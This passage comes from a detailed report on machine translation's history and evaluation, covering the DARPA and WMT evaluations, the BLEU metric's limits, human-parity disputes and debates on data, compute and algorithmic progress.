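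In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues gave the objection its best-known name, "stochastic parrots". *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* describes a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words it has seen, based on how likely they are to combine and without reference to meaning. This description is almost literally correct for phrase-based translation. For neural networks, it is a guess about the mechanism that researchers can check. The stitched pieces can't be whole sentences, because there are too many possible sentences for a system to have seen them all.

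The two sides have since moved further apart. In their book *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Alex Hanna call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines" and argue that readers supply the meaning, because people can't help imagining a mind behind fluent language. That is a good explanation of why a conversation feels convincing, but a weaker one of why a translation turns out to be right when someone checks it against the facts. On the other side, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, revised since Searle's death in 2025, says that if models diagnosed disease better than diagnosticians and argued law better than lawyers, insisting that they understand nothing would look like "sad sour grapes". Bender and Hanna could accept those achievements, if they were real, without changing their minds about meaning.

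### What a translation can refute

Bar-Hillel and Wilks both predicted failures in machines' performance, which anyone can test for by giving a system enough new sentences about pens and soldiers. The bear example is a similar test. Block's argument and the charge of parroting concern how a system gets its results, so testing them requires examining its internal workings, or at least giving it material it cannot have memorised. Searle's conclusion and Bender and Koller's definition of meaning concern comprehension, so even a perfect translation of every book in the world would not count against either.

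Searle's argument undercuts Bar-Hillel's, though people often combine them as if they supported each other. The man in Searle's room gives flawless answers without understanding them. If that is possible, good translation doesn't require understanding in Searle's sense. Yngve's claim that machines would translate adequately only when they could "understand" the text therefore needs a weaker sense of the word, such as the ability to use facts that the text leaves out. A critic can still use Searle's argument against a machine that translates well, but then has to give up the claim that a machine without understanding would translate badly.

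## Measured translation quality since 1992

In 1992 DARPA began testing the three machine translation teams it was funding alongside established commercial programs. Evaluators could therefore compare IBM's Candide directly with Systran, the rule-based program that some considered the best in the world.

### More fluent, less accurate

White and O'Connell describe the 1993 round in *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program*. Each French-English system received 22 texts of 300 to 500 words, eight of them general news and 14 about company mergers and acquisitions. Eleven native English speakers, none of them translators, judged the translations. For fluency, they rated each sentence from one to five for how well formed it was. For adequacy, they compared the machine translation with an expert's, which was cut into fragments of 5 to 20 words, and rated how much of each fragment's meaning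 the machine's version preserved. The organisers divided the average rating by five, so scores could range from 0.2 to a perfect 1. They also scored the 1992 output this way.

Berger and colleagues published the French-English results:

| | Fluency, 1992 and 1993 | Adequacy, 1992 and 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Systran (rule-based) | 0.466, 0.540 | 0.686, 0.743 |
| Candide (statistical) | 0.511, 0.580 | 0.575, 0.670 |
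| People working with Candide | 0.819, 0.838 | 0.837, 0.850 |
| People working alone | 0.833 | 0.840 |

The human translators were novices, usually students, and the paper gives only one score per measure for their unaided work. Neither program came close to those scores. Candide's 0.580 for fluency corresponds to an average rating of 2.9 out of five.

Candide wrote better English than Systran but kept less of what the French meant. When the evaluators answered questions about the texts, they scored 0.813 with Systran's translations and 0.729 with Candide's. A sceptic could have predicted this, since Candide had learned what English looks like by counting English words, but its counts of word pairs had taught it less about what the French meant. Bar-Hillel had warned against this sort of smooth but unreliable output.

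A less damaging explanation for Candide's lower adequacy is that it had learned mostly from parliamentary debates and was being tested on business news, while Systran's developers had spent years extending it to many subjects. If unfamiliar vocabulary was the problem, more varied text would help. Candide's adequacy rose faster than Systran's, and the gap shrank from 0.111 to 0.073 in a year. But Systran was also improving, and White and O'Connell confirmed that its higher scores came from real changes to the program.

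The trial also produced better evidence of usefulness than IBM's earlier keystroke counts. In 1993, novices who revised Candide's draft with its editing tool took 62.5 percent as long as they did translating unaided, and their translations scored slightly higher. Professionals might have gained less, as the Canadian translators did when they tried Weidner.

### A score that counts matching words

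The 1993 round took more than 12,500 separate judgements, far too many for a researcher who wants to know by the afternoon whether a change has helped. In 2002 Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM proposed an automatic substitute in *BLEU*. The score depends on the word sequences that a translation shares with one or more human ones, called references:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the machine's single words that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on up to p₄ for four-word sequences. Each sequence counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, so a program can't score well by writing "the the the". BP is a penalty for translations shorter than the reference. It equals 1 if the machine's text is at least as long as the reference, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and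 c is the length of the machine's text.

Suppose the reference is "the minister will answer the question on Monday" and the machine writes "the minister will answer this question Monday". Six of the machine's seven words appear in the reference, as do three of its six word pairs, two of its five triples and one of its four quadruples. The fourth root of 6/7 × 3/6 × 2/5 × 1/4 is 0.455. The machine used seven words where the reference has eight, so the brevity penalty (BP) is e^(1 − 8/7), or 0.867, and the BLEU score is 0.455 × 0.867, or 0.39.

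If the machine had written "the minister will answer the question on Tuesday", it would have scored 0.84 despite getting the day wrong, because the other seven words are in the right order. BLEU was designed for whole test sets, where researchers hoped such misleading scores would average out, and among similar systems they often did. But BLEU cannot distinguish a harmless difference in wording from a serious error.

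Researchers soon used BLEU to build systems as well as to test them. A phrase-based system combines weighted scores from several components, and in 2003 Franz Och published a method for choosing the weights that give the best BLEU score on a sample text. A rule-based system has no such weights to tune. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 and found that nearly 99 percent still used BLEU and about three quarters used no other measure of quality.

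In 2005 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compared translation systems on Arabic and Chinese news, with BLEU as the official score. Google's statistical system came first in both languages. It scored 0.513 from Arabic, ahead of 0.466 for the next system and 0.108 for Systran. The result greatly improved the reputation of statistical translation and of Google.

*Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) compared BLEU scores with human judgments of the Arabic translations. The entry that people ranked first came sixth by BLEU. English speakers had edited that entry from a statistical system's output, and their improvements apparently moved the text away from the wording of the references. In a second test, from French into English, BLEU placed Systran, a rule-based system, much lower relative to two statistical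 systems than human judges did. A statistical system trained on parliamentary debates learns the stock phrases that the reference translators also use, while a rule-based system takes a correct word from its dictionary that may not be the one in the reference.

This criticism was hard to dismiss as resentment of the statistical method's success, since Koehn had helped to invent phrase-based translation. It doesn't overturn the 2005 result, in which Google also beat other statistical systems by a clear margin. But the gap between 0.513 and 0.108 is not a reliable measure of the difference in quality between the statistical method and the rule-based one.

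### Google's neural system

By 2016 Google wanted to replace its phrase-based system with a neural one. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) reports a comparison in which speakers of both languages scored translations of sentences from Wikipedia and news sites on a scale from zero to six. From English into Spanish, the phrase-based system averaged 4.89, the neural system 5.43 and human translators 5.50. From Chinese into English, the averages were 3.69, 4.26 and 4.64.

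Google summarised these results as a 60 percent reduction in translation errors, but the figure did not come from counting errors. It is the share of the rating gap between the old system and human translators that the new system closed. For Chinese, this is (4.26 − 3.69) / (4.64 − 3.69), or 60 percent. The gain was still very large for a single change of method, and raters preferred the neural system in all six language directions Google reported.

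In the same paper, Google reported giving its English-French network extra training that directly rewarded higher BLEU scores. BLEU rose from 40.35 to 41.16, but the human rating went from 4.46 to 4.44.

### Human parity

In March 2018 Microsoft announced that its system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined parity narrowly, as no significant difference between raters' scores for machine and human translations of a test set. Bilingual crowd workers rated the sentences one at a time, and the system met this definition.

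Two groups repeated the comparison to check the claim, and both found faults in the test. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, showed professional translators either single sentences or whole articles and asked which translation was more faithful to the Chinese. With single sentences, the translators chose the machine's version 50 percent of the time and the human's 41 percent, a difference that could be chance. With whole articles, they chose the machine's 37 percent of the time and the human's 52 percent. A system that translates one sentence at a time may give the same company two names in one article, and raters can't notice this if they see only single sentences. The translators preferred the human versions for fluency in both conditions.

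Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found that half of the Chinese test set was English news translated into Chinese, so the machine was translating that half back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing. On articles first written in Chinese, the human translations were significantly better than the machine's, and on the rest there was no clear difference. Professional translators also saw a wider gap between human and machine translations than other raters did.

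So the claim was premature, although it took professional translators judging whole articles to show this. Crowd workers continued to rate machine translations generously. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), professional translators marked and classified every error in translations from a 2020 competition, a procedure called MQM. They clearly preferred the human translations, even where crowd workers had rated the machine translations as equal or better.

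*Transforming machine translation* (Popel, Tomkova and colleagues, 2020) reported a result that held up better than others from these years. It compared an English-Czech system with a professional agency's news translations in a blind test that gave raters the surrounding context. Raters found the machine better at preserving meaning and the human translators more fluent. If a program that only counts words is expected to be fluent but inaccurate, this system had the opposite weakness. It was a neural network, and its designers had given it no more representation of meaning than IBM gave its statistical system Candide.

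### When the reference stops being the best translation

The best continuing record comes from the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which gives all entrants the same new texts and has people rate the results. For some language pairs, the raters also score a human reference translation without knowing that it is human. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) collects these ratings for the pairs that professionals judged with MQM. The human reference ranked first in five of six pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three pairs in 2024. That year it came second of 15 from Japanese into Chinese and eighth of 15 from English into Spanish, and the two references from English into German came sixth and ninth of 19.

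A WMT reference is the work of whichever translators the organisers could hire, so a system that beats it hasn't necessarily beaten the best human translators. In 2024, professional raters marked at least one error in between 19 and 87 percent of the reference passages, depending on the language pair. But in 2022, raters found errors in 86 percent of the English-to-Chinese reference passages, and the reference still came first. Machine translation has improved enough that ordinary professional work no longer reliably ranks first.

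The 2025 organisers responded by making the test harder. They used a program to predict which documents would be difficult to translate and kept the hardest ones (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). For most language pairs, professional annotators marked the errors in each passage as minor or major and then gave it a score from 0 to 100, a method called error span annotation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model, did better than all other systems in 14 language pairs. The human reference translations were in the top cluster (entries that the ratings couldn't reliably separate from the best) for only six of 15 pairs.

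The automatic ranking had a different winner. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a smaller specialised system, came first by automatic scores in all but one language pair, but human raters placed it considerably lower. The organisers' *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) had warned of a bias in favour of systems that produce several translations and use an automatic score to choose among them, since these systems select their output by the kind of score that is then used to rank them. WMT (2026) decided not to publish a preliminary automatic ranking for 2026.

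### The 2026 results

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the human ratings for 16 language pairs from the data that WMT released. Human translations made from scratch had the highest average score. Other references, which people had made by correcting machine output, came eighth, behind six of the competing systems, when every passage counted equally, and second when every document counted equally. Much of the difference comes from spoken material, because the transcript of a short video is one passage and one document, while a set of software texts can be dozens of passages. The comparison excludes models released after 2 July 2026, the deadline for submitting translations.

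The best machines and hired professionals now seem close enough in quality that their order depends on the language, the kind of text and the method of averaging. The data can't establish that people have regained the lead they lost in 2024 and 2025, because the human translations cover only six of the 16 pairs and different systems were rated on different passages. Kanojia and colleagues call the ranking descriptive only.

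The leading systems are close to each other too. Kanojia and colleagues compared their own entry with the six strongest systems on the same passages, and the results put the six within about three points of one another on the 100-point scale. The six include the general-purpose models Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 and several systems built on language models for the competition. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes one that generates a series of candidate translations and then selects among them by a round-robin vote. Another, described in *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026), is a model with 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A small model can now produce high-quality translations if it has been trained specifically to translate.

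Language models are also used to judge translations, and their judgments don't always match people's. The automatic judge in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked corrected machine output first and human translation from scratch in the middle. It may simply favour polished text. It may also penalise human translators for departing from the structure of the source, which would be a fault in the judge.

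### Fluent Russian in place of Kazakh

Modern automatic scores use neural networks trained on human ratings, and some need no reference translation. They are much better than BLEU at recognising a paraphrase, but they can fail badly. Kanojia and colleagues had seven models translate 3,277 documents and used such scores to pick the best version of each. In about 145 cases, the chosen version was in the wrong language. Of 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian, and most of the wrong choices for Belarusian were in Ukrainian. The text was fluent and probably accurate, but the scores didn't reflect that it was in the wrong language.

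They added a language check, which removed these cases, and chose translations mainly by the score that had agreed best with people the year before. That score had ranked the better of two translations higher only 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. In the human ratings, the entry was within about two points of the strongest systems where the selected translation came from GPT-5.5 or Gemini, but 14 to 17 points behind where it came from a smaller open model.

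Matching words with a reference translation still works for coarser comparisons. A metric related to BLEU that counts shared sequences of letters ranked 30 systems in nearly the same order as human raters did, whether the references were human or chosen by machine. But it still gives higher scores to systems whose wording resembles the reference, a bias that lowered Systran's scores in the 2000s. This helped GPT-5.5, which had written 23 percent of the machine-chosen references and scored highest against them, though human raters ranked it eighth.

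Small differences between today's best systems are therefore hard to trust unless people have judged them. Kim and colleagues also found that none of the eight automatic scores they tested reliably detected replaced names in a reference translation, such as a little-known painter changed to Pablo Picasso. Such changes reversed up to eight of the 36 pairwise comparisons among nine systems.

### Where the best systems fall short

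The translators WMT hires are a reasonable stand-in for Bar-Hillel's average qualified translator. On news and similar texts in widely used languages, the best systems now match them and often score higher, so his prediction has failed there. Results are more mixed for other kinds of text and less widely used languages.

Speech and social media are the hardest material that WMT tests. In 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.6 on text-only documents and 74.7 on those that came with a video or screenshots. Raters judged translations of speech against the video, while many systems worked from an automatic transcript that contained errors. Part of the failure therefore comes from speech recognition, and some entrants have begun to translate directly from the video. Another part is Bar-Hillel's problem in a new form, because the picture may contain the fact needed to determine what a sentence means.

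Literature is probably harder to translate than the WMT results suggest. In 2025 literary texts got the best ratings of any category, but the English material was two chapters of an amateur story from a fan fiction site, and the organisers had too few literary texts to select the difficult ones as they did for news. Marking errors is also a poor way to judge prose. *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (Zhang, Zhao and Eger, 2024) found that language models' translations were more literal and less varied than those of human translators. A reader of novels would notice this even if no single sentence were wrong.

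The longest English documents in the 2025 test were two chapters of about 5,000 words each, so the test can't show whether a system keeps names, tone and plot consistent through a whole book. In a separate WMT task that year, systems scored close to the maximum on single sentences with specialist terms but still fell short on whole financial documents.

Model size seems to matter more for less common languages. The fluent Russian came from a pool that included several small models, while the strongest systems averaged about 82 in both Armenian and Kazakh. They averaged only 69 in German, but this doesn't mean that German is harder, because raters in different languages use the scale differently and saw different mixes of text. Kanojia and colleagues' comparison doesn't cover the smallest languages in the 2026 competition, such as Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi. The oldest method, rule-based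 translation, is still used for Northern Sámi. According to the conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, one team built its Northern Sámi translator with Apertium, a rule-based system, by combining existing dictionaries and translating the rules.

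## Experiments on data, computing power and new ideas

Since 1990, translation programs have had more and more text to learn from and faster and faster computers, and researchers have kept changing the method. Rising scores alone can't show which of the three caused the improvement. Researchers can test this by changing one and keeping the other two fixed, and they have done so for text and for methods. Computing power is harder to isolate because many new methods are mainly better ways of using it.

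### More text for the same method

Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, studied the simple task of choosing between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". Any well-edited text provides free training examples, since the writer has already picked the right word. Researchers had usually trained programs for this task on a million words or less, but Banko and Brill trained four standard learning methods on up to a billion. All four were still improving at that size, and the weakest did better with a billion words than the best did with a million. They suggested that researchers reconsider how they divide their money between refining methods and collecting text.

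The task suits this approach, because the few words around "than" usually settle the matter. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, tried the same thing on translation at Google. They varied the language model and counted sequences of up to five words in as many as two trillion words of text. The best smoothing methods were too expensive at that size, so they used a cruder one, which they named "stupid backoff". For sequences of three words it works like this:

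S(z|x y) = count(x y z) / count(x y), if "x y z" occurs in the text

S(z|x y) = 0.4 × S(z|y), if it doesn't

If "found riches in" never occurs, the program drops "found", checks how often "in" follows "riches", and multiplies the result by 0.4. The numbers for all possible next words don't add up to one, so they are scores, not probabilities. The group named the method "stupid backoff" when they thought such a simple scheme couldn't possibly work. It did worse than proper smoothing on small collections of text, but the difference nearly disappeared as the collections grew.

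Each doubling of the text added roughly half a BLEU point, on the 100-point scale, when the text was news like the test material, but only about 0.15 points when it was general web pages. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) describes a fixed gain per doubling as normal for phrase-based systems. Equal gains therefore require more and more text, since going from one trillion words to two trillion adds no more than going from one billion to two billion did.

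Results like these led Alon Halevy, Norvig and Fernando Pereira, all then at Google, to argue in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009) that researchers should stop acting as if their goal were elegant theories, and should embrace complexity and use data instead. They wrote that translation and speech recognition are no easier than other language tasks, but had advanced faster because people translate and transcribe every day for their own reasons, leaving examples that a program can learn from. They also held that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less.

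That last comparison is a little unfair because the elaborate model had less data. The Google experiment varied the text and the smoothing, but every model in it counted short sequences, so it couldn't show what a different kind of model would do with the same text.

### Counting without a limit on length

By 2024 researchers could test how well counting word sequences predicts text, with as much data as a large language model gets. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes an n-gram model built on five trillion word pieces, with no limit on n. To predict the next word piece, the program finds the longest stretch of text immediately before it that also occurs in the collection, and counts what came next there. A table of all the sequences would have at least two quadrillion entries, so the program instead keeps a list of every position in the collection, sorted by the text that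 starts there. This puts all the occurrences of a sequence next to each other, and the program counts them when needed.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on human-written documents, with a training collection of 360 billion word pieces. They first removed training documents that overlapped heavily with the test documents, because otherwise the program could have copied the answers. The program gave the correct next word piece a probability of more than half in 47 percent of cases, compared with 29 percent for a model limited to sequences of five word pieces. When the program found a match of at least 15 word pieces, it was right more than three quarters of the time.

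Much of that success came from completing long words such as "hippopotamus", common phrases and names that the text had already begun. After "educated at Tr", the program could supply the rest of "Trinity College". But it was poor at producing the first piece of a name, which is where a writer has to know the fact. In half of all cases the longest match was six word pieces or fewer, so nothing earlier in the document affected the prediction.

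The counts still captured regularities that neural networks had missed. Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, had a perplexity of 4.65 on the test text, meaning that on average it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.65 equally likely word pieces. Averaging its predictions with the counts lowered this to 3.95. With the counts, a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 did better than the larger model alone. When the combined model generated text, though, it sometimes chose completely irrelevant words and then drifted off topic. Liu and colleagues concluded that it was not ready to replace neural models.

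Wilks assumed that a program able to count very long sequences could easily write novels. This program can count sequences of any length, but even with a neural network's help it wanders off the subject. Almost no long sequence occurs twice, so removing the limit on length helps only where a text repeats something already written. If brute force means counting longer sequences in more text, it did not produce today's translation quality.

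### Different methods on the same text

*Is Neural Machine Translation Ready for Deployment?* (2016) compares phrase-based and neural systems trained on the same United Nations documents, in all 30 directions between six languages. The neural system was as good or better in every direction except French into Spanish. In many directions involving Chinese, it was better by 7 to 9 BLEU points. If each doubling of the text for its language model adds half a point, a phrase-based system would need 14 doublings, or about 16,000 times as much text, to gain seven points. The half-point figure comes from other languages and texts, so this is only a rough estimate of how much the change of method helped.

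The advantage of neural translation depended on the amount of training text. Koehn and Knowles trained neural and phrase-based English-Spanish systems on 386 million words, then on half of that, a quarter, and so on down to 1/1024. With the smallest amount, the neural system scored 1.6 BLEU and the phrase-based one 16.4. The neural system began to score higher at about 15 million words, and with all the text it scored 31.1 to the phrase-based system's 28.4. It also beat a phrase-based system whose language model was trained on an extra two billion words of Spanish, which scored 30.4.

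The neural system also failed in a more misleading way, by producing fluent text with the wrong meaning. One test sentence began "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama". After training on the smallest amount of text, the system turned this into good Spanish about a coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination. In another experiment, Koehn and Knowles trained German-English systems on one kind of text and tested them on another. A neural system trained on translations of the Koran translated the German for "look around you" as "Take heed of your own souls." A phrase-based system trained on medical texts produced "Schaue by dich around", which is obviously not a correct translation.

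It looked as if neural translation was a brute-force method, useless without a great deal of text. Rico Sennrich and Biao Zhang suspected that the settings were at fault. Koehn and Knowles had trained every neural system with settings that suit large collections, as other researchers also did. Sennrich and Zhang (2019), in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, kept the text fixed and changed the settings step by step, for translation from German into English:

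| | BLEU with 100,000 words | BLEU with 3.2 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based system | 15.9 | 26.6 |
| Neural system, usual settings | 0.0 | 25.7 |
| With general improvements to the network and its training | 7.2 | 31.9 |
| With a smaller vocabulary of word pieces | 12.1 | not tested |
| With smaller batches of examples | 12.4 | 32.0 |
| With more random deletion of words and connections in training | 15.9 | 33.6 |
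| With further tuning | 16.6 | 32.8 |

Deleting words at random stops the network from memorising its few examples, and a smaller vocabulary means that each word piece appears more often in the training text. With these changes, Sennrich and Zhang's neural system beat the statistical system at every amount of training data they tried. The lead was slight at 100,000 words, where both systems translated badly. It was clear at 3.2 million words, whereas Koehn and Knowles's neural system needed about 15 million to catch up. Sennrich and Zhang used no extra text, so the improvement came entirely from how they trained the network.

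The transformer is the best case for ideas over brute force, because it used the standard training text and less computing than its rivals. From English into German, Google's neural system of 2016 was trained with 2.3 × 10^19 arithmetic operations and scored 24.6 BLEU. Vaswani and colleagues used the same number of operations to train their larger transformer, which scored 28.4. Their smaller one scored 27.3 with 3.3 × 10^18 operations, about a seventh as many. It also beat several copies of Google's system working together, which scored 26.3 and needed more than 50 times as much computing. From English into French, where the training text was eight times larger, the smaller transformer scored 38.1, below the 39.9 of Google's 2016 system. The larger one scored 41.8.

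But the transformer was partly an idea about how to use computers efficiently. Earlier networks read a sentence one word at a time, and each step depended on the one before. A transformer handles all the words of a training sentence at once, which suits graphics chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel. The larger model trained in three and a half days on one machine with eight such chips. The method reduced the computing needed at the scale of 2017 and made it practical to use far more later.

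### The Bitter Lesson

In 2019 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay on what he thought 70 years of AI research had taught. He argued that when researchers build their own knowledge into a program, this helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then levels off, and a method that relies on more search or learning eventually overtakes theirs. He concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", because computing keeps getting cheaper.

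Translation fits the pattern fairly well. The grammar IBM added helped at first, but phrase-based systems later worked without most of it, and neural networks then replaced the phrase tables. Both changes allowed systems to learn more from a large collection of text.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in a post called *A Better Lesson*. He argued that human ingenuity had only moved to other parts of these systems. For example, people designed the structure of the networks that recognise objects in photographs so that they can identify a cat wherever it appears in the picture, and people select and label the training examples. Brooks also doubted that computing would keep getting cheaper at the old rate.

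Michael Nielsen, a writer with a background in physics, disputes one of Sutton's examples. Sutton credited the victory of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue over Garry Kasparov in 1997 to massive search. Deep Blue did examine about 200 million positions per second, but it judged them by some 8,000 features, many of which came from chess experts. One of those features, which concerned rooks whose path is only half blocked by a pawn, was critical in the second game. Later programs learned chess from the rules alone and surpassed people, as Sutton would expect. Nielsen guesses that the same approach, run on the computers of 1997, would have lost badly to Deep Blue. He complains that Sutton's word "ultimately" doesn't help anyone who has to choose a method for the next five or ten years.

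Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* gives a third explanation of the same match, crediting a collection of 700,000 grandmaster games. The essay lists six famous advances in AI and finds that they came on average 18 years after the algorithm was proposed but less than three years after the data became available. One of them is Google's success in the 2005 translation evaluation, which the essay attributes to a 17-year-old method and text that Google had gathered that year. This dating overstates the role of data, because the 1988 method translated word by word, while Google's system used phrases and a technique for tuning weights that Och had published in 2003. Dating the algorithm from those improvements would shorten the gap from 17 years to two. The essay's timing argument depends on treating every later improvement as a mere "variant" of the original idea.

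Sutton himself doesn't regard large language models as a clear instance of his lesson. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they use enormous amounts of computing but are also a way of putting in human knowledge, since they learn by imitating what people have written. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another bitter lesson. The point about human knowledge applies even more strongly to translation. IBM's program started with almost no knowledge of French, but every sentence pair in Hansard was the work of a professional translator. People supplied the knowledge in both rule-based and statistical systems, but the statistical ones learned from examples, so nobody had to work out what the translators knew.

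### How fast methods improve

Researchers now try to put a number on the contribution of ideas. They ask how much less computing a new model needs to match an old one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score for each model. They then assumed that the score depends on training compute as follows:

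C = k × log F + b

C is the capability score and F the number of operations in training. The slope k measures how much capability rises with computing alone, and b measures the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes from the same family, which had the same training recipe. The average over three families of Meta's Llama models was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of

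e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The uncertainty is very large. If k is small, computing explains less of the improvement and methods explain more. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a yearly factor of 4, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and a factor of 20. Ho and colleagues put the full range at 1 to 50, and a factor of 1 would mean that methods contributed nothing. Their b also covers the whole training recipe, data as well as algorithms, so a company that filters its text better will appear to have better methods.

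Anthropic knows how much computing it used to train its Claude models. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that much of the recent growth in capabilities came from better algorithms and not only from more computing, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders had generally guessed too high. If researchers overestimate the computing behind recent models, estimates like the one by Ho and colleagues will attribute to computing some gains that came from better methods.

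McCandlish is unlikely to undervalue scale. He and Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, were among the researchers who showed in 2020 that a language model's errors fall smoothly and predictably as the computing power used to train it grows, which encouraged companies to build much larger models. McCandlish still calls computing an important foundation. Even 10^25 operations, a tenth of the ceiling he gave, is more than 400,000 times what the larger transformer used in 2017. Methods may have contributed much of the recent growth, but on top of a very large amount of computing power already in use.

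In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the many techniques in modern AI as mostly ways of harnessing a simpler process, which is training a predictor on a very large body of text. Models now go through a second stage of training, in which they learn by reinforcement to solve problems and write code. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that measures of prediction do not capture the effect of this second stage.

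All these efficiency figures also leave out results that only one method can reach, because they compare the resources two methods need to reach the same result. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) argues that most progress probably lies in making new capabilities possible, where an efficiency ratio would be astronomical or meaningless. In translation, for example, nobody can say how much more text stupid backoff would need to write as well as a transformer, because possibly no amount would be enough.

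### Methods that pay off only at scale

Anyone who describes progress with a single yearly factor assumes that a better method saves the same share of computing for everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small networks and changing one component at a time. They started from the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Most components they tested saved less than half the computing. Together, the changes made a small modern network 7.9 times as efficient as the older kind. Multiplying the separate effects gives 21.7, so some of the improvements overlapped.

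Most of the missing gain seems to come from the transformer itself, and this gain grows with the size of the network. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one word at a time, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better level.

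A little algebra shows how this can happen. Suppose that the avoidable part of a model's error shrinks in proportion to F^(−α) for the old method and F^(−β) for the new one, with β larger than α, and that the two are equally good at some amount of computing F₀. To match the new method at F operations, the old one then needs more computing by a factor of

(F / F₀)^(β/α − 1)

If β/α is 1.25, the new method is 10 times as efficient as the old one at 10,000 times F₀, and 100 times as efficient at 100 million times F₀. At a ten-thousandth of F₀, the new method needs 10 times as much computing as the old one. A researcher with a small computer would test it, find that it did worse than the old method, and give it up.

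Gundlach and colleagues extended their measured trends to the computing budgets of 2023 and attributed a factor of 352 in algorithmic progress to the change from LSTMs to transformers. Another factor of 3.7 came from dividing the budget better between the size of the network and the amount of text. In 2020, Kaplan and others had recommended using the budget mostly for size, but researchers at DeepMind showed in 2022 that size and text should grow together. The better division counts as algorithmic progress, though in practice it meant training on more text. Everything else contributed a factor of about 2.6, for a total of roughly 3,360.

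That still leaves the total 6.5 times short of the earlier estimate, and the figure of 352 is uncertain. It extrapolates trends from networks with fewer than 30 million parameters to training runs of more than 10^22 operations, so a small error in the slope would change it greatly. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had reported that any improvement in the slope from new methods was negligible. But that study fitted curves to published models, and the newest methods usually appear in the largest models, which makes the effect of the methods hard to separate from the effect of size. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at each size, so their evidence that the slopes differ is stronger than their estimate of how much that difference contributed by 2023.

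If a method's advantage grows with scale, a company can measure algorithmic progress just by buying more computing power, without discovering anything new. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of networks that use only some of their parts for each word, which are about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers at any size. A series of ever larger networks of this kind appears to gain 63 percent in efficiency every year when compared with an LSTM, but gains nothing after the first doubling when compared with an ordinary transformer. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects this distortion to be small inside AI companies, because they probably measure their progress every few months.

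*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a deliberately extreme formula to show the problem:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A stands for the quality of the algorithms and T for training compute. With A at 50 and T at 100, capability is 5,000. Doubling A raises it to 10,000, but doubling A again has no effect until T also grows. If T then doubles, capability rises to 40,000. Nobody can divide that last increase fairly between algorithms and compute, because neither doubling would have produced it alone.

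Neural translation was in much the same position in 1993. IBM had about 29 million words of French, more than Koehn and Knowles's neural system needed to overtake the phrase-based one. But a workstation that did 100 million operations per second would have taken more than 1,000 years to train the smaller transformer, so the IBM group could not have used the design even if they had known it. Counting words was the better method on their computers, and moving from it to the transformer required a new design as well as faster computers.

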